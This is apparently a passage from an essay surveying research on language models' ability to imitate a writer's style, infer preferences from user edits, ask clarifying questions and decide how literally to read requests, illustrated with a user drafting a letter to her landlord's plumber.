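Newer models haven't solved this problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested models on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if it was as close to the samples as another review by the same person would normally be. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and both versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded.

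Gemini did better largely because it copied. When given a simple prompt, it wrote reviews that contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, while there were 58 in the same comparison between the reviewers' own reviews. It also adapted sentences, changing one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" to "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

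The models may have noticed each person's style but failed to reproduce it. A longer prompt with explicit guidance on style and a strong instruction not to copy made little difference. Gemini's success rate rose from 29% to 36%, and it still produced 690 exact matches. If the models had simply overlooked the style, the guidance should have helped more. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier research in which language models identified authors remarkably well. So models may be better at recognising a style than at writing in it, though neither study tested both skills in the same models. That would explain some weak paragraphs even if the models understood the writer.

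### Learning from corrections

People who can't describe their own style can still correct a draft. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) shows how a model might learn from those corrections. The model compares its own summary of an article with the user's revision and lists the preferences the changes imply, such as shorter sentences or a less formal tone. It then follows the list when it summarises the next article.

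If Ruth changed "I would greatly appreciate your assistance" to "Could you help?", a model could infer that she likes short, plain requests. But if she changed "Wednesday" to "Tuesday", the edit would reflect a fact about her week rather than a preference, and a model that confused the two might put Tuesday in all her letters.

Unedited text is harder to interpret. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a language model simulated users with hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting and closing. Some of these users acted on only a few of their preferences each time, as real people probably do. Someone who corrects only the greeting may like the rest, or may be in a hurry.

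The corrections also depend on the first draft, since people may accept a sentence they would never have written. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that a poor draft can limit the quality of the final text. Its method therefore infers preferences from what people write on their own and puts them into a description the user can read and change. This is useful because a wrong inference does more harm if nobody can find it.

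Simulated users probably make inferring what a writer intends look easier than it is, because a model that edits from a written list of preferences is likely to be more consistent than Ruth, who has never made such a list.

### Asking instead of guessing

A model can't infer from the letter which days Ruth is free, but it could find out by asking one question. Asking is less useful when the letter already contains the answer, as it does for the number of days, or when Ruth doesn't care.

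Models often don't ask for clarification when they should. In a test reported in *CollabLLM*, GPT-4o asked for it on only 15% of ambiguous questions. This doesn't prove that it missed the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones and found that they recognised ambiguity but rarely asked about it. These models understood more than their responses showed, as did the model that can state a paragraph's purpose but writes it badly.

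Simply telling a model to ask doesn't work well either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depended on whether the query was really ambiguous. The other measured how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log *p*(right answer, given the reply) − log *p*(right answer, without the reply)

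Here *p* is the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the right answer. "Which days are you free?" would get a large reward, because Ruth's reply would make Tuesday and Thursday far more likely. "Could you tell me more?" might get almost none. A letter has no single right answer, though, so a version of this reward for writing would need another target, such as the letter that the user eventually sent.

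*CollabLLM* trained a small Llama model by simulating how a conversation might continue after each possible response and rewarding the responses that led to better results. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions. It also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

They then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained version. The trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. The prompted version was about 6% slower than the original, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". But participants had to talk to the assistant for at least eight turns, which may have favoured one that asked questions.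 They also rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show that other readers would have preferred the documents written with the trained version.

People often don't ask about ambiguous wording. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and a language model in conversations about building with blocks. Speakers often left their wording vague to save time, and their partners rarely asked what they meant. The model did ask, for example about which block "the previous one" referred to. A clarifying question is useful only if the answer affects the result.

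The user also has to be able to answer the question. Ruth could say at once which days suit her, but someone who has just started a time-travel story may not know whether the heroine should save her mother until they have read a draft. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined both conditions in software development, using 700 incomplete tasks to estimate which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to success.

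### The hidden cost of a question

Answering an assistant's questions takes time and can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before it responded. Everyone saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

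In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, then follow that preference but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They reviewed each response for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty responses without changes, compared with 39%. Errors were especially easy to miss in the parts of the task that the questions had covered. People accepted 60% of responses with an error there, but 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

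People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct responses (76% compared with 61%), so the questions didn't only harm judgement. The responses after questions also matched people's preferences better, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable response. The responses were prepared recommendations of about 200 words, not drafts that people would send under their own names. Still, after telling a model which days she is free, Ruth could easily see the right days in the letter and not notice that it asks Mr Hale to fix the leak himself.

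### How literally should a model take a request?

A model can't ask about everything, so its developer has to decide how far it should act on the user's unstated wishes. Following instructions literally is easy to predict and check, but it can produce something that no sensible person would want. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's example, a user asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor. If the agent does exactly that, the vendor might also receive the company's internal comments about pricing.

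A model that acted on inferred wishes would avoid that mistake, but it might infer a wish the user doesn't have. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared how people and models revised the same kind of writing. When people edited their own work, they changed its meaning only a little, and in varied directions. Models made much broader changes, even when the prompt gave them specific feedback. If Ruth asked for help with her spelling, a model might also smooth her prose and remove the bucket from her letter.

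The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. An earlier list of the Spec's guidelines, reproduced by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also includes stating assumptions. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention changes to this advice.

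Stating an assumption often takes less effort than asking a question. A model could write Ruth's letter with two invented days and add a note that she should replace them. But this works only if the model notices that it is assuming something. A model that reads anger into the bucket may treat the anger as a fact about the letter, and so never flag it as an assumption.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic argues that fixed rules are more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise prefers to explain its reasons, so that Claude can use judgement. The document covers Anthropic's own instructions to Claude, not a user's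 request for a letter, but the trade-off is much the same, because a model that uses judgement can handle a request nobody planned for but is harder for the user to predict.

For most writing, the harm from a wrong guess depends on whether the user will notice it. If a model wrongly guesses that Ruth wants a friendly letter, she will see that as soon as she reads it and can ask for a colder one. But she could miss a wrong day, because "Wednesday afternoon" looks just as plausible as "Tuesday afternoon", and then the plumber will arrive at an empty flat. So a model could reasonably guess the tone from the rest of her letter and leave blanks for the days.
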